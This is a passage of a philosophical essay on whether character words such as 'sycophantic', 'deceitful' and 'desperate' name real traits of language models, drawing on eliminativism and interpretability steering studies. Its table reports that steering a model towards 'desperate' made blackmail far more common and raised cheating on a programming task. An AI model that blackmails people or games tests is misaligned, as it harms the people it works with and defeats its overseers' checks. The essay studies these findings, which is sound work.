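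Even so, the eliminativist, who wanted character words out of the science altogether, may have to keep them in descriptions of what the model represents. She can reply that the model's categories needn't match ours, and the "provocative" latent suggests that sometimes they don't. But a category learned from human writing about people probably resembles one of ours.

The step from representing a trait to having it may also be easier than the witch example suggests. A man who thinks he is a witch gains no powers, but a man who models himself on a flatterer with everyone for years has become one. Having a shallow trait is mostly a matter of reliably behaving that way, so a model that uses its idea of an obsequious person to decide what to say to every user is obsequious. This argument applies only when the representation produces the matching behavior. Anthropic found that strongly amplifying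 a feature for unsafe code made Mythos Preview refuse to go on, so in that case a strong representation of bad conduct led to good conduct. The argument also fails for deep concepts such as guilt, since someone can act guilty for years without feeling any guilt.

*Three frameworks for AI mentality* objects to saying that a model only plays the part of a flatterer, because comparisons with role-play usually presuppose someone underneath who is doing the playing. An actor who plays Iago has his own character, which has little to do with Iago's. If a model is only playing the Assistant, we should be able to ask what it is like when it isn't. When Lu and colleagues steered models away from the Assistant, the models played other parts, such as people with names and birthplaces. There may be nothing else to find, in which case the part a model plays by default is the best candidate for its character.

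### From needing a word to needing it for good

Even if researchers today can't find some features, understand them or state what they know about them without trait words, it doesn't follow that they will always need the words or that the words refer to anything. Priestley needed "phlogiston" for all those purposes, but the word referred to nothing, and chemists soon managed without it.

More generally, whether scientists keep a word and whether it names something real are separate questions, and history has examples of every combination.

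| Word | Do scientists still use it? | Is there such a thing? |
|---|---|---|
| Planet | Yes, though they believe very different things about planets than Ptolemy did | Yes |
| Consumption | No, they say "tuberculosis" | Yes |
| Ideal gas | Yes, because it makes calculations simple | No, real gases only come close |
| Phlogiston | No | No |

Even if the dependence objection showed that character words will always be part of the science, they could be useful without being strictly true of any model, just as "ideal gas" is a useful term although no real gas is ideal. And if researchers dropped every trait label, models might still have the traits, just as people still had tuberculosis after doctors stopped calling it consumption.

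An old argument against eliminativism has a similar weakness. Critics argue that nobody can assert that there are no beliefs without believing it, so the eliminativist refutes herself. The usual answer, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia, is that the link between asserting and believing is part of the theory she rejects. The dependence objection is fairer because it is based on things researchers actually do, such as writing a rubric for evil. But it also assumes that a tool used to build something must remain part of it.

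The eliminativist's argument is no better if she claims only that someone could replace character words in principle. Ramsey and colleagues admitted that their network might contain hidden beliefs, as critics suggested, but said that this bare possibility was no serious threat without some reason to think it likely. By that reasonable standard, the bare possibility of a future vocabulary without character words shouldn't worry anyone who uses them now.

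Attempts to replace these words are better evidence than either inference. If every plain substitute for a word fails at the same point, that is some reason to think the word does something the substitutes can't. "Deceitful" currently looks like such a word, because plain descriptions can match it on one task but don't carry over to the next. "Desperate" looks easier to replace, since a phrase about a goal becoming unreachable may predict as much. This evidence is weak in both directions, because researchers have been trying for only a few years and haven't tried very hard, but it suggests that the answer could differ from word to word.

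### Keeping part of a word

If so, researchers could revise trait words one at a time, keeping whatever holds true of models and dropping the rest. Ramsey and colleagues quote the philosopher William Lycan, who is willing to give up large parts of what people say about belief and conclude that we were wrong about a lot of things, without concluding that there are no beliefs. Chalmers agrees with the Churchlands that "belief" and "desire" are crude terms, and expects researchers to design more precise successors. Some of these would apply to very simple systems, such as a thermostat, which may not have beliefs but represents the temperature and has a target.

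The word "desperate" illustrates what a revision might involve. We can compare four things people ordinarily expect of desperation with what Sofroniew and colleagues found in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

| Ordinary expectation | Finding |
|---|---|
| It drives people to break rules when a goal is slipping away | Steering towards "desperate" made blackmail far more common in an early version |
| It shows in how they talk | Steering raised cheating on a programming task with no sign of emotion in the transcript |
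| It lasts for a while | The vector follows whatever emotion matters for the next few words |
| It belongs to the person who is desperate | The vector also responds to the emotions of users and fictional characters |

Only the first expectation is fully met. Lycan would presumably say that the model has a kind of desperation, and that we were wrong about it in several ways. Ramsey and colleagues think his view is too generous, because the same reasoning would imply that phlogiston exists and is oxygen, and that chemists before Lavoisier were just very wrong about it. They have no rule for deciding when a revised concept has become a new one, and say it is a matter of judgement.

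A practical rule might be to keep a character word as long as it helps people make correct predictions that a plainer phrase wouldn't. "Cautious" does well by this rule so far, because steering towards it made Mythos Preview more careful. "Guilt" does badly, because nobody has shown that it helps people predict anything that "registers that a rule is being stretched" would not.

Revision can also split a word into several. The philosopher Paul Griffiths, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia describes, argues that "emotion" covers at least three kinds of thing: quick automatic reactions like fear, slower states like jealousy, and patterns that a culture creates. He wants psychologists to use the separate categories. "Sycophantic" might likewise turn out to cover both praising people and agreeing with their mistakes, with a different mechanism behind each. The eliminativist would then be right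 about the broad word, but her opponents could point out that both narrower words still describe how the model treats people.

The main danger is that readers will miss the revised meaning. A researcher may use "guilt" in a thin sense that she has defined carefully, and a journalist who reads her paper will read it in the full sense. McDermott feared that the programmer would mislead himself in the same way. Chalmers suggests "goals" and "models" in place of "desires" and "beliefs", partly because the replacements have fewer human connotations. Hewitt and colleagues would mark a machine's version of a concept with a subscript.

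Sometimes the problem goes away by itself. Engineers have talked about a computer's "memory" since the 1940s, and some people objected that the word suggested a mind. It now means a place to store data, and nobody takes it to imply a mind. Whether we call this the survival or the elimination of the everyday concept hardly matters for laptops. It matters more for "deceitful", because people blame whoever the word describes, and they would still do so if the word took on a thinner meaning.
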